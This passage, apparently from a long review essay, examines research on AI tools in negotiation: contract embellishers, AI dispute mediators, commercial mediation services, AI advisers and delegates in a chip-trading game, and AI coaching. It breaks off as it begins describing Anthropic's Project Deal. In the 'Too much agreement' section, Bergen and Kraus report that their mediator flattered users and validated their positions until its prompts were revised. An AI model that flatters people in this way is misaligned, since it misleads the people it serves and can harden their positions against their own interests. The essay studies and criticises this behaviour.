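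The interviews offer some evidence that the proposals reflected what people wanted. Yang and Nyarko used GPT-5.5 to classify the wishes expressed in 152 interviews. Among people whose views it could classify, 39 of 50 wanted a term on who would pay the transaction fees, 36 of 51 wanted one on payment speed, and 53 of 80 wanted one on the timing of the transfer. The AI often added such terms. Public recognition or promotion came up in the most interviews (109), but only 29 of the 105 people with a classifiable view wanted it. The interviews therefore gave the AI information it could not have got from a standard contract.

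However, these counts combine buyers and sellers, so they don't show whether the two people in a pair wanted the same payment date or opposite ones, or what either would have given up to get the date they wanted. A deadline benefits both people if both want a fast transfer. But if the proposal makes the seller pay the transfer fee and leaves the price unchanged, the buyer gains what the seller loses, and the seller needs some other term in return.

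Two weaknesses affect the comparison between the groups. Prolific assigned participants at random, but the groups filled up at different rates on launch day, so their members did not take part at exactly the same times. This would matter only if people who took part at different times also rated their agreements differently. The survey results also cover only people who reached a deal. Eleven of the 172 pairs did not, and if the promise of an AI round affected which pairs failed, the remaining pairs in the two groups would differ slightly. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a difference of 0.74 points, and neither affects the 65 acceptances.

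Those acceptances are still evidence of a real benefit. Each person could reject the proposal and keep the existing deal, and had a small amount of money at stake. Yang and Nyarko also point out that people tend to prefer the status quo, which should have made them less likely to accept new terms. Participants in ten pairs did refuse, so acceptance was not automatic. And since the price almost never changed, a participant who misjudged the proposal would usually have lost little, perhaps the trouble of helping with the transfer.

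The same fact limits how much they could have gained. Even if all 65 accepted proposals were Pareto improvements, acceptance alone doesn't show whether they recovered most of the hidden value or almost none of it. Acceptance can also be misleading for more general reasons, such as people's trust in a fluent explanation.

The 87 per cent is also not directly comparable with the one in eight on Inspire. Inspire's users could decline to enter the post-settlement phase, and most did, whereas every pair in the AI group that reached a deal went through the interviews as part of the study. A fairer comparison is with the 52 Inspire pairs who chose to reopen their deals, 21 of whom improved them. Even then, the Inspire figure is based on the parties' own ratings of their deals, while Yang and Nyarko's is based on acceptances. It is still unknown whether people outside an experiment would agree to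 the interview.

Yang and Nyarko suggest three ways to strengthen the evidence: using scenarios with scored payoffs, giving the comparison group a similar interaction after the negotiation, and checking later whether people carried out and valued the added terms. Another useful test would be to offer some pairs the same standard clauses whatever they said in their interviews. If those pairs accepted as often as pairs given tailored proposals, and were as satisfied, the AI would be supplying a good template. If the pairs given tailored proposals scored better, the AI would be using what they had told it to find value.

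The AI also proposed new terms for all 75 pairs. That is reasonable when most agreements cover only price. But the experiment apparently included no deals that were already on the Pareto frontier, so it could not show whether the AI would recognise such a deal and leave it unchanged.

### Contract embellishers

In a November 2026 working paper, the law professor Horst Eidenmüller calls this kind of tool a "contract embellisher". Yang and Nyarko, who had already collected their data by then, describe the paper as a brief conceptual report that makes a similar suggestion without testing it. In *Game Over* (2024), Eidenmüller examined AI that helps or replaces one of the negotiators, and warned that sophisticated parties could use it to claim more for themselves. A neutral embellisher instead works for both sides and starts only after they have finished dividing the money.

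*Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) proposes a closely related approach, in which an AI would take private information from both parties and formulate the best contract terms without necessarily revealing that information. This could find gains that an embellisher would miss, since agreeing on a price early can rule out some trades. But the parties would disclose their priorities while the price was still open, and they would have to rely on the AI to keep their information confidential and divide the gains fairly.

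How much an embellisher can do depends on whether it may change the price. In the machine sale, the trade worth 68 points to each side leaves the price halfway, so fixing the price does no harm if the parties start from the even split. But if delivery were the only other issue still open, the seller should give up her date only for a higher price. An embellisher that cannot change the price avoids reopening the parties' main dispute, but it also cannot propose trading the delivery date for a higher price.

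## Do AI mediators help while a dispute is still open?

A contract embellisher can help only people who already have a deal. In a dispute, one person makes a claim, the other rejects it, and they may never agree on anything. Hale and Gratch (2026) point out in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* that anger can win concessions from someone negotiating a purchase, but people in a dispute often respond to it with more anger. Angry people are also worse at judging what the other side wants, so a mediator may have to calm them down before they will consider a trade.

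### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI mediator could do both. In their scenario, a buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They must settle four issues: the refund (full, partial or none), the buyer's review, the seller's review, and apologies.

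The researchers recruited 164 people online to play the seller, while OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, a person mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were also online workers, not trained professionals. Both kinds of mediator had almost the same instructions, which were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, but to step in if, for example, the conversation turned hostile or reached a deadlock. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. Whenever the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides.

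After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3, based on how much they got of what they wanted. If the dispute ended without a deal, neither the seller nor a human mediator earned a bonus.

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues beforehand. The researchers scored the deal by that division, although sellers' priorities had shifted somewhat when the researchers asked again at the end. The buyer's weights were the same every time. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, so the experiment mainly tests how well they use known priorities and provides much less evidence about whether they can discover them.

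### Measuring the room for a trade

Because the sellers chose their own weights, some disputes offered more room for trades than others. Hale and Gratch measured this with a formula:

integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)

Here b and s are the lists of the buyer's and the seller's weights, and b · s is the sum, over all issues, of the buyer's weight times the seller's weight. |b| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared weights, and |s| is the same for the seller. The fraction, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when both sides spread their points in the same proportions and 0 when no issue matters to both.

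The table applies the formula to the experiment's buyer, the average seller, and an invented seller who cares mostly about her reputation.

| Issue | Buyer | Average seller | Invented seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 10 |
| Buyer's review | 14 | 30.3 | 70 |
| Seller's review | 16 | 15.7 | 10 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 | 10 |
| Integrative potential with this buyer | – | 0.08 | 0.59 |

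For the average seller, b · s is 57 × 38.9 + 14 × 30.3 + 16 × 15.7 + 13 × 15.1, or 3,089. The buyer's |b| is 62.2 and the seller's |s| is 53.9, which multiply to about 3,353. Dividing 3,089 by 3,353 gives 0.92, so the integrative potential is 0.08.

A dispute with a low score can still offer both sides sizable gains. In this one, which scores only 0.08, suppose the average seller and the buyer settle on a partial refund and leave both reviews up. If the seller instead gives a full refund and the buyer takes down the bad review, the buyer gains 28.5 points on the refund and loses 14 on the review, a net gain of 14.5. The seller loses about 19.5 points on the refund and gains 30.3 on the review, a net gain of almost 11.

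The formula also ignores whether the two sides want opposite outcomes or the same one. The machine sale scores 0.19. If the seller had the buyer's weights, it would score 0, although both sides would still gain by choosing the location they both prefer. The score measures the room for trades across issues but not the value of compatible issues. Apologies may be a compatible issue in the jersey dispute. Each side earned points for receiving an apology, so two apologies could satisfy both.

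### Calmer sellers and more suggestions

Disputes mediated by the AI ended in impasse least often, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance (p = .53).

| Mediator | Disputes | Deals | Walk-aways | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47% |
| Novice human | 50 | 21 | 29 | 58% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 32 | 54% |

The AI mediator may still have made a difference, because an experiment with groups of this size could easily have missed a real effect of 10 or 15 percentage points.

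The evidence on emotion is stronger. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message, and the researchers compared the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the AI intervened, but did not change significantly when a human intervened. Outbursts often pass by themselves, so the researchers also checked the disputes without a mediator at the moments when GPT-5 mini would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly there either.

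The negative score combines anger, fear and sadness. When people rated a sample of the messages, their ratings of anger matched GPT-4.1's moderately well (a correlation of 0.58), but their ratings of sadness and fear hardly matched (0.10 and 0.03). For anger alone, the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = .07). The AI probably calmed the sellers, at least for the next message, but this did not produce significantly more deals.

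The clearest difference was that the AI proposed trades at 38 per cent of the points where it could have spoken, while the human mediators did so at 7 per cent. In one dispute, the AI asked whether the two sides would accept either a full refund for the returned jersey, with the buyer paying the postage, or a partial refund with updated reviews. A human mediator told another pair only that both would have to make some compromises. The human mediators could see the same priorities as the AI but evidently did not use them.

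Some of the gap may reflect how much the AI did in each message. Its messages served about three purposes on average, such as asking for evidence, clarifying a point and suggesting an offer, compared with about one for human messages. The AI also proposed terms outside the four issues, including store credit and who would pay for shipping, but the scoring didn't count these.

### Did the suggestions create value?

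Hale and Gratch tested whether the suggestions led to better deals by comparing joint points in the AI-mediated and human-mediated disputes. If the AI was finding trades, its advantage over the human mediators should have grown as integrative potential rose. It did seem to grow, but the result was marginal (p = .056). If there were no such pattern, chance would produce one at least this strong about one time in 18. The pattern was significant for sellers' points (p = .04) but not for buyers' (p = .16).

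The comparison also leaves out the disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that the AI created more value than the parties would have created alone. The same pattern would appear if the AI did nothing useful and the novices hindered the parties. This is plausible because the novices' disputes had the highest impasse rate of the three groups.

Joint points also depend heavily on whether the two sides made any deal, because a walk-away counted as zero points for both and 55 of the 105 mediated disputes ended that way. If the AI only persuaded more people to agree when integrative potential was high, it would seem to be finding trades even if the deals were no better. The warm agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition posed the same problem. Comparing only the 50 completed deals would help show whether the AI led to better deals or just more of them, although 50 is a small number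 and the kinds of dispute that ended in a deal may differ between groups.

The AI buyer makes the results harder to generalise. When two people argue over this jersey, about one dispute in five ends in impasse, but more than half did in this study. Hale and Gratch chose an AI buyer partly to ensure that the disputes needed mediation. GPT-4o may have conceded less readily than a typical customer, and it may also have responded to another model's suggestions differently than a person would. The sellers may not have known that their mediator was an AI. The researchers told them afterwards which participants had been AI, and had made those with an AI mediator wait before the start, apparently to imitate the time needed to find a human one. People might be less willing to accept suggestions from a mediator they know is an AI.

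### Tests with two human parties

Earlier tests of AI mediators did not let them talk to the parties. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes about matters such as noise and undelivered parcels. The researchers and six law students drafted a mediator's message for each dispute, and so did GPT-4o. Evaluators who did not know which message was which rated GPT-4o's at least as good as the human one in 84 per cent of cases. They rated its choice of approach, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information, at least as good in 62 per cent.

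None of the people who wrote or judged the messages had experience as a mediator, and no disputant replied to any of the messages. The evaluators often marked the human messages down for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. But Hale and Gratch think specific suggestions are a likely reason the AI succeeded. A high rating for tact is therefore poor evidence that a message would help people find a trade.

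Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, collected 98 disputes over a jersey between two people, with a third, inexperienced person as mediator. The parties reached a deal in 81 per cent of disputes when the mediator intervened and 77 per cent when the mediator stayed silent, which was not a significant difference. The researchers then asked GPT-4o where it would have intervened in each dispute. When the human mediator's timing was closer to GPT-4o's, 11 per cent of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29 per cent of the rest.

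They take this as a sign that language models would mediate well. But a calm dispute gives neither a human nor an AI much reason to speak, so their timing would match best in the disputes that were most likely to settle anyway. The researchers also found that people got better results when they intervened for the same reasons as the AI. Calm disputes are a weaker explanation for that result, though it is still only a correlation. They acknowledge that firm conclusions require testing a language model directly between two human disputants. Hale and Gratch's later experiment did this for only one side of the dispute.

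*SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a language-model tool for couples who argue by text message, based on a method called nonviolent communication. Thirty-one people tried it in simulated conflicts, and 14 of them (seven couples) then used it in real ones. For ethical reasons, the couples could switch to their usual chat for anything too private or sensitive, so the tool may have missed their worst arguments. The tool is designed to change how partners speak to each other rather than to find better terms.

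*An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt, 2026), a registered study that runs until March 2027, may provide a larger comparison. It will compare bargaining through an algorithm with people exchanging offers directly, an unaided condition missing from Hale and Gratch's analysis of joint points.

### Preparing people in private

A mediator can also talk to each party alone before they meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, which found that 34 per cent hold no substantive conversations of this kind in civil cases and 61 per cent hold none in family cases. AI could make these conversations cheap enough to be routine.

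Bergen and Kraus built a system from four GPT-4o modules. A dialogue module asks a person in the dispute about their preferences, what they could give up and how the others involved might see things. A prediction module estimates what the person cares about and how they feel, and a critic module checks each reply before the person sees it. A summary module writes a one-page report for a human mediator.

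In their first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. For 8 to 10 minutes, 20 of them talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator. The AI's estimates of the students' answers had a typical error of 0.61 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. (The researchers used root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

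Unlike Hale and Gratch's experiment, this is direct evidence about discovering what people want, and it compares the AI with professionals. It is less clear that the estimates would help anyone find a trade. Only three of the prediction module's eleven estimates concerned how important the issues were, while the rest covered matters such as frustration and trust in the mediator. A student could also rate all three issues 5 out of 5, and a mediator who predicted those ratings perfectly would still not know which issue the student would give up first.

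Afterward, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident that the outcome would be good for everyone. Only the students who had talked to the AI felt significantly better prepared to stay true to their principles. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other side, although this matters more for finding a trade than staying true to one's principles does.

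### Too much agreement

Affirming content also appeared in more of the AI's messages than the human mediators' (36.6 per cent compared with 18.9 per cent), and students often commented that the AI was too positive. When one user said they didn't want to dust or vacuum, the AI called this a reasonable preference and suggested pairing it with a chore they would do.

Students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 among those who talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who talked to a human. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI hardened people's positions. If chores, quiet hours and guests all matter more to someone after the conversation, that person will be willing to concede less.

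But a rise on a single issue isn't necessarily harmful. A student who realises that she badly needs quiet evenings but doesn't mind guests is easier to make a deal with, because she now knows what to ask for and what to offer. An average across the three issues cannot distinguish this from stubbornness. The groups were also small, and the study did not test whether the affirming messages caused the change.

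Bergen and Kraus then revised the prompts, instructing the dialogue module to affirm people's views only when this would help in the negotiation and to push back when that would be productive. It had to challenge vague answers, ask what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently, and check whether the person had realistic hopes and a backup plan. The critic could now issue a warning, and had to reject replies that only validated the person or let a vague answer pass.

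With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent, slightly below the human level. The stricter critic sent back 22.2 per cent of draft messages, up from 2.6 per cent. Students' confidence in their own negotiating rose significantly, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, which may be because the AI flattered them less or only because the sample was small. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether the issues became less important to these students, so the revision fixed the conversation's tone but may not have made anyone more flexible.

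No negotiation followed in either study, so there is no evidence that the preparation led to better deals. The system also could not have found a trade by itself, because it talked to only one person and knew nothing about the roommates' preferences. Bergen and Kraus plan to use it with every party to a dispute and give the reports to a human mediator, who could then compare the parties' priorities.

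Lawyers complain of a similar hardening among clients who consult AI on their own. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports their view that AI gives litigants unrealistic expectations about their claims and makes cases harder to resolve. The lawyers are not neutral, since they also complain that these clients second-guess them, but the mechanism is plausible. A client who overestimates what a court would award also overestimates her walk-away value, and so may refuse a settlement that would leave her better off.

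### AI in real disputes

Professional mediators do more than search for trades. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 of them, and 16 were interested in AI that would support a session without taking it over. One mediator said that someone may ask for the heating to be turned down when the emotion behind the request comes from an uncle's death from pneumonia three years earlier, which a list of issues and points would not show. Many of the mediators also avoid prescribing solutions, and judge their success by whether people can talk civilly afterwards rather than by the agreement. An AI that proposes trades at 38 per cent of its opportunities would probably seem too pushy to some of them, even if the trades were good.

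Commercial services make proposals more readily. Dyspute.ai runs an AI mediator called Adri, which LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) describes as best for two-party disputes over less than $25,000. According to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, Adri interviews each party privately and then immediately proposes a settlement, which both sides vote on. If either side rejects the proposal, Adri can revise it using the parties' confidential feedback, or the parties can make counteroffers. The first version was fully automated, but many testers wanted a human involved, so a human mediator can now monitor the case and step in.

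Adri's private interviews should help people be open about their priorities, but each side can see how the other voted. Suppose Adri proposes that a landlord return $900 of a deposit, and the tenant votes yes while the landlord votes no. The landlord now knows the tenant would accept $900 and can hold out for paying less. Yang and Nyarko's participants decided privately whether to accept a proposal.

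Adri also works only from the case file and does not estimate what a court would decide. Apart from any documents the parties provide, it has only what they tell it, much like the mediators in Fey and Ramsay's theorem. The Australian service amica does use outside information. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it shows separating couples a division of their property close to what a court would probably find just and equitable. It draws on 1,300 family law scenarios, and a lawyer checks each suggested division. These suggestions could correct the unrealistic expectations that lawyers complain about. Jason Ward writes in CBA National's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026) that amica has helped more than 17,000 couples reach agreement since 2020.

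That figure shows that people will use such a service, but amica is for couples who separate amicably, and many of them might have agreed without it. A couple can also divide their assets by a fair percentage and still miss a trade that both would prefer. If one partner would much rather keep the house and the other would rather have the savings, an even division by market value could satisfy both or disappoint both, depending on who gets what.

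Other reports from real cases concern a single sum of money. In *AI Can Now Resolve Commercial Disputes* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2025), a mediator gave a language model the papers from 12 anonymised disputes and asked it for a settlement figure for each. After the mediator carefully adjusted the prompts, every figure was within 10 per cent of what the parties had agreed. The predictions are impressive, although the mediator may have tuned the prompts to those same disputes. They are not evidence of joint gains, because a figure that matches the parties' settlement leaves out any gains the parties missed.

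In a lease dispute described in the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, a landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator asked ChatGPT for a figure, and the parties' scepticism about AI apparently helped them get past the impasse on their own. Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case* reports that an earlier tool, Smartsettle ONE, settled an English claim for about £2,000 in unpaid fees in less than an hour. Its algorithms spare the parties the usual exchange of offers, and saving them months of argument is worthwhile even if they have nothing to trade.

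Mediation is usually confidential, so researchers have little data on real cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) worked around this in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* by having language models play both the mediators and the parties in 330 real Chinese civil disputes. They measured whether the parties accepted the solution, how satisfied they were and how far they had converged on the key issues. Measuring these separately is sensible, as the researchers report signs of "surface-level consensus". But the simulated parties had nothing at stake, and none of the measures compares what each party got with what it could have had.

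Courts could provide better evidence. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, Stanford Law School and the company ODR.com announced that they would design and test an online system for resolving cases. They have promised a rigorous evaluation but have not yet published results. Settlement rates and satisfaction will be easiest to measure. If the system includes AI mediation, the court could also privately show each party a few alternative settlements and ask whether they would have preferred any to the one they signed. If both parties preferred the same alternative, the mediator would have missed a gain.

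## What happens when each negotiator has an AI adviser or delegate?

A mediator needs both parties' consent, but either party can consult an AI alone. An AI that works for one side usually knows only that side's priorities, and its job is to improve that side's result. It can still create joint gains, because the other side has to accept any deal it proposes. But it can also use what it infers about the other side to claim a larger share for its own.

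### A game of trading chips

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026; a different team from PieArena's) compared an adviser, a coach and a delegate in the same game. People recruited online traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the analysis covers the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished.

Each player starts with chips of several colours and privately knows what a chip of each colour is worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. Each player's walk-away value is the value of their original chips, and they earn whatever they gain beyond it.

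The gains come from trading one colour for another. Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 40 to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to Ann and 60 to Ben. Both prefer green, so Ben would lose 20 cents by giving Ann a green chip for one red. If she gives him two reds for the green, she gains 10 cents and he gains 20.

The researchers divided each group's total gain by the largest gain any set of trades could have produced, so 1 is the maximum. In an earlier study of the same game, 72 groups without AI averaged 0.537. People tended to propose cautious trades and one-for-one swaps, which seem fair but rule out deals like Ann's second offer. AI agents playing one another in a simulation averaged 0.595, which was better than people but still missed about 40 per cent of the possible gain.

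The agents and all three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025. Players could change or ignore the adviser's recommendations and the coach's comments on their plans. They could read the delegate's reasons for a move but could not stop the move.

Each group played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order. Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI, and the other players could not tell whether they had.

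### Players preferred the adviser but gained more with the delegate

The table shows how access to each kind of help changed the groups' results compared with the earlier groups without AI, and what players thought of the help.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the group's share of the maximum gain | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| p-value | .888 | .506 | .033 |
| p-value corrected for making three comparisons | 1.000 | 1.000 | .100 |
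| Proposals made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |

Only the delegate seems to have helped much, and the evidence for that is weak. Making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one will look impressive by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant.

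Access to the delegate also raised each player's own gain by an estimated 0.028, or 0.043 after adjusting for people who never used it to make a proposal. These figures add no independent evidence beyond the group effect. The first is a third of that effect, because three players share the group's gain, and the second is the first divided by the 64.6 per cent of players who used the delegate for at least one proposal.

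The effect is also surprisingly large. Adding 0.084 to the human average gives 0.621, which is more than the 0.595 that agents achieved alone, even though people still made about half the proposals without AI. If the delegate had only replaced some human proposals with its own, the expected gain would be about half the difference between people and agents, or roughly 0.03. Mixed groups may do better than either people or agents alone, but the true effect may also be smaller than the estimate.

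The baseline adds some uncertainty because it comes from the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues used the same recruitment criteria, pay and game interface, but the participants may still have differed. That could make all three kinds of help look better or worse than they were, but it could not explain why the same groups gained more with the delegate than with the adviser.

The players' preference for the adviser may have been reasonable. The instructions deliberately did not tell them that the AI traded better than people, and many of those who chose the adviser said they liked staying in control. The estimated personal benefit of access to the delegate was also small, less than a dollar on an average bonus of $4.50. Some people may reasonably give up that much to make their own decisions. In a real contract the gain could be much larger, but so could the harm from a mistake that the user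 had no chance to veto.

### Did people filter out good suggestions?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". The AI proposes good trades, but people who can change or ignore its suggestions return to the cautious trades they would have made anyway.

Only 30.5 per cent of the coach's users changed their offer after reading its feedback. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept to their original decision 96 per cent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

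The evidence is weaker for the adviser. Players who asked it for a proposal submitted 71 per cent of its suggestions unchanged. When they changed a suggestion, they made the trade smaller in 49 per cent of cases and larger in 37 per cent. The next table shows the trades that other players accepted, excluding a few in which the AI failed to respond.

| Accepted trades | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
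|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed with the AI | 158 | 157 | 160 |
| Average joint gain from these | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Proposed without the AI | 157 | 200 | 186 |
| Average joint gain from these | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Proposals made with the adviser led to almost as many trades as the delegate's, and the trades were almost as good. Trades that people proposed by themselves account for 88 per cent of the extra value in the delegate games (calculated as the number of trades multiplied by the average gain). These trades were more numerous and more valuable when a delegate was available. People's changes to the adviser's suggestions therefore cannot be the main reason the adviser did worse.

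Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder proposals improved the other offers in the game. But they acknowledge that the adviser's proposals were about as good and did not have this effect. Alternatively, skilled bargainers may have been happy to take an adviser's suggestions but preferred to play for themselves rather than hand a whole turn to a delegate. Their good trades would then count as unaided in the delegate games and as AI-assisted in the adviser games. This could explain the averages in the table but not the higher total, which may be partly due to chance.

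Time pressure may also have made the adviser and the coach less useful. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than ten of those seconds to respond. Players with the adviser then had to read the recommendation and decide what to do, while the delegate acted for them. Someone negotiating a lease over several days would have time to ask the adviser why it recommended a trade. A fairer comparison would stop the clock while the AI was working.

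The researchers propose a compromise in which the delegate announces its move and carries it out unless the user objects within a set time. Users could then catch a delegate that had misunderstood their priorities, a mistake that could not happen in the chip game because the researchers assigned the values. But if users felt they had to check every move, they would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

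### Players who did without the AI

Zhu and colleagues found no sign that the delegate raised the group's total by taking advantage of players who didn't use it. Players who never used it to make a proposal earned 0.218 of the maximum on average, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for players in the earlier groups without AI.

The increase over the earlier groups was 21.6 per cent, but it was not statistically significant (p = .054, or .16 after correction). The comparison is also unreliable because these people chose not to use the delegate and may have been better traders to begin with. They always had the option of using it, so their results are weak evidence about people who cannot afford an AI or don't know that the other side has one.

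Players didn't know who was using AI, which may also have helped. The researchers hid this so that players would judge each offer on its merits. They warn that players who knew some offers came from an AI might become suspicious and trade more defensively, which could eliminate the benefits.

If people without a delegate gain as much as those with one, each player would prefer to keep control of their own trades and have the others delegate. The group could then end up with fewer delegates than would be best for everyone.

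### Executives who prepared with a language model

Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, reported much larger gains in a study of 120 senior executives negotiating a simulated business deal. In *The Future of Negotiation*, an episode of the podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise, he says that joint gains were 84.4 per cent higher when both sides used a language model than when neither did. When only one side had a model, buyers who used it got 48.2 per cent more value than their counterparts, and sellers who used it got 40.6 per cent more.

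The model was mainly a tool for preparation. Participants attended two and a half hours of training on using language models in negotiation. Those with a model then spent an hour using it to analyse their position, consider what the other side might want and rehearse the conversation. The negotiation lasted 35 minutes, and those with a model could consult it during one three-minute break.

This comparison tests a whole programme of preparation rather than the AI alone. If the unassisted executives did not have similar training and an hour of structured preparation, those would explain some of the difference. Ordinary training probably wouldn't explain a gap this large, since it added only about 2.4 percentage points in Warsitzka's data. But an hour spent listing the other side's likely interests might help more than a general course.

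The meaning of the 84.4 per cent depends on what Rana counted as a gain. If it is an increase in total points, the unassisted pairs reached at most 54 per cent of the maximum, whereas negotiators in Warsitzka's data averaged 85 per cent. Either these executives did unusually badly without AI, or the figure counts only gains above some starting point, such as the parties' walk-away values, which would make the percentage larger. In the machine sale with alternatives worth 40 points each, moving from the even split to the best trade raises total points by 36 per cent but the gain over those alternatives by 180 per cent.

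The one-sided results show who got more, but not how much value there was in total. A 60–40 split gives the buyer 50 per cent more than the seller, close to the 48.2 per cent that Rana reports. Negotiators could reach that split by dividing a fixed total or by finding a deal that improved both sides' results, so it doesn't show whether the model helped the buyer find value or only take it.

The study is also small for such precise percentages. The 120 executives make 60 pairs, so if Rana divided them evenly among the four combinations of assisted and unassisted buyers and sellers, each combination had only 15 pairs.

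Rana's explanation is that both sides worked out creative options in advance, so they had less need to share information or build trust. In the interview *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, Rana says pairs in which both sides used a model exchanged less information. According to a summary of the study in *The Future of Negotiation*, information sharing rose by 28.7 per cent, but elsewhere in the same episode Rana says it fell.

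The explanation for the result depends on whether sharing rose or fell. If it rose, the models may simply have encouraged people to discuss their priorities, which older research already associates with better deals. If it fell, the models must have helped people guess each other's priorities. A language model might guess well in a standard business exercise, where buyers and sellers have typical concerns, but less well with a real counterpart whose concerns are unusual.

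Rana also advises sales and procurement teams on preparing with AI, and so has a commercial interest in the result. The study is some evidence that preparing with a language model can help both sides, but its percentages are too unreliable to predict how much other negotiators would gain.

### Coaching before and during a negotiation

Preparation can also help people face a conversation they are afraid to have. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of preparing to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Of the 267 participants, 134 used Trucey (an AI coach the researchers built on theories of negotiation), 66 used ChatGPT, and 67 read a handbook.

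Trucey's users first described their real boss's personality. Trucey then gave them advice over several messages and played the boss so they could rehearse. Trucey reduced users' fear more than ChatGPT did, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The handbook did better than both AI coaches on usability and psychological empowerment, which includes people's sense that they can choose how to act.

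The researchers interviewed 15 people to find out why. The interviewees valued the handbook because it covered everything in one place and they could return to it at their own pace. Many found the AI's advice wordy and fragmented, but liked being able to practise an uncomfortable conversation. A coach that gave users a short guide to keep and then let them rehearse might combine the advantages of both.

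The best kind of preparation may also depend on the person. *Not My Truce* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) divides the same participants into three personality types. Outgoing, conscientious and emotionally stable people benefited most from the handbook. Less outgoing people who were also less open to new experiences gained more confidence in their abilities from Trucey than from ChatGPT. The third type, who were more anxious and less agreeable and conscientious, benefited little from any kind of preparation. These differences need to be confirmed in a larger group, because only 67 people read the handbook and they were split among the three types. The two papers also give different OpenAI models for Trucey, GPT-4.1 in the first and GPT-4o-mini in the second.

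The trial measured how ready people felt to negotiate, not how their negotiations turned out. Less fear might help an employee ask for a raise at all, which could be worth more to her than a clever trade. But it wouldn't show her that her boss can't raise her pay this year but would happily let her work from home.

*ACE* (2024) tested whether coaching improves later performance. Its designers collected recordings of MBA students negotiating and worked with experts to list the mistakes that negotiation instructors look for. Users negotiated, received feedback on their mistakes, and negotiated again. They improved more than people who received no feedback and, according to the Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit*, more than people who received another kind of feedback, so the benefit did not come from practice alone.

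ACE both coaches the user and plays the other side, so these results concern one person's skill rather than gains for two people. A user who learns to make a more ambitious first offer has improved as a negotiator but may only be taking more from the other side, while learning to ask about priorities is more likely to help both.

A preregistered MIT study presented by Harang Ju at the same summit is closer to the question of joint gains, because both negotiators are human. Some pairs negotiate without AI, some get AI-suggested chat messages that only improve the fluency of their writing, and others get suggestions that also emphasise warmth or dominance. The fluency group is a useful control because, without it, any effect of the warm or dominant suggestions might be due only to clearer messages.

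Ju's summary hypothesizes that AI will improve both the value of deals and how fair they seem, but it reports no results. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI Meets Negotiation* states that real-time feedback can boost performance "if applied thoughtfully". That is reasonable advice, but it can't replace the comparison between Ju's groups. It will also matter whether any increase in value goes to both sides, particularly when one of them has a dominant coach.

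### When one side has the better AI

Anthropic's *Project Deal* studied sales in which AI agents represented both sides and some agents were stronger than others. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees in San Francisco took part for a week in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and Claude agents then did all the bargaining.

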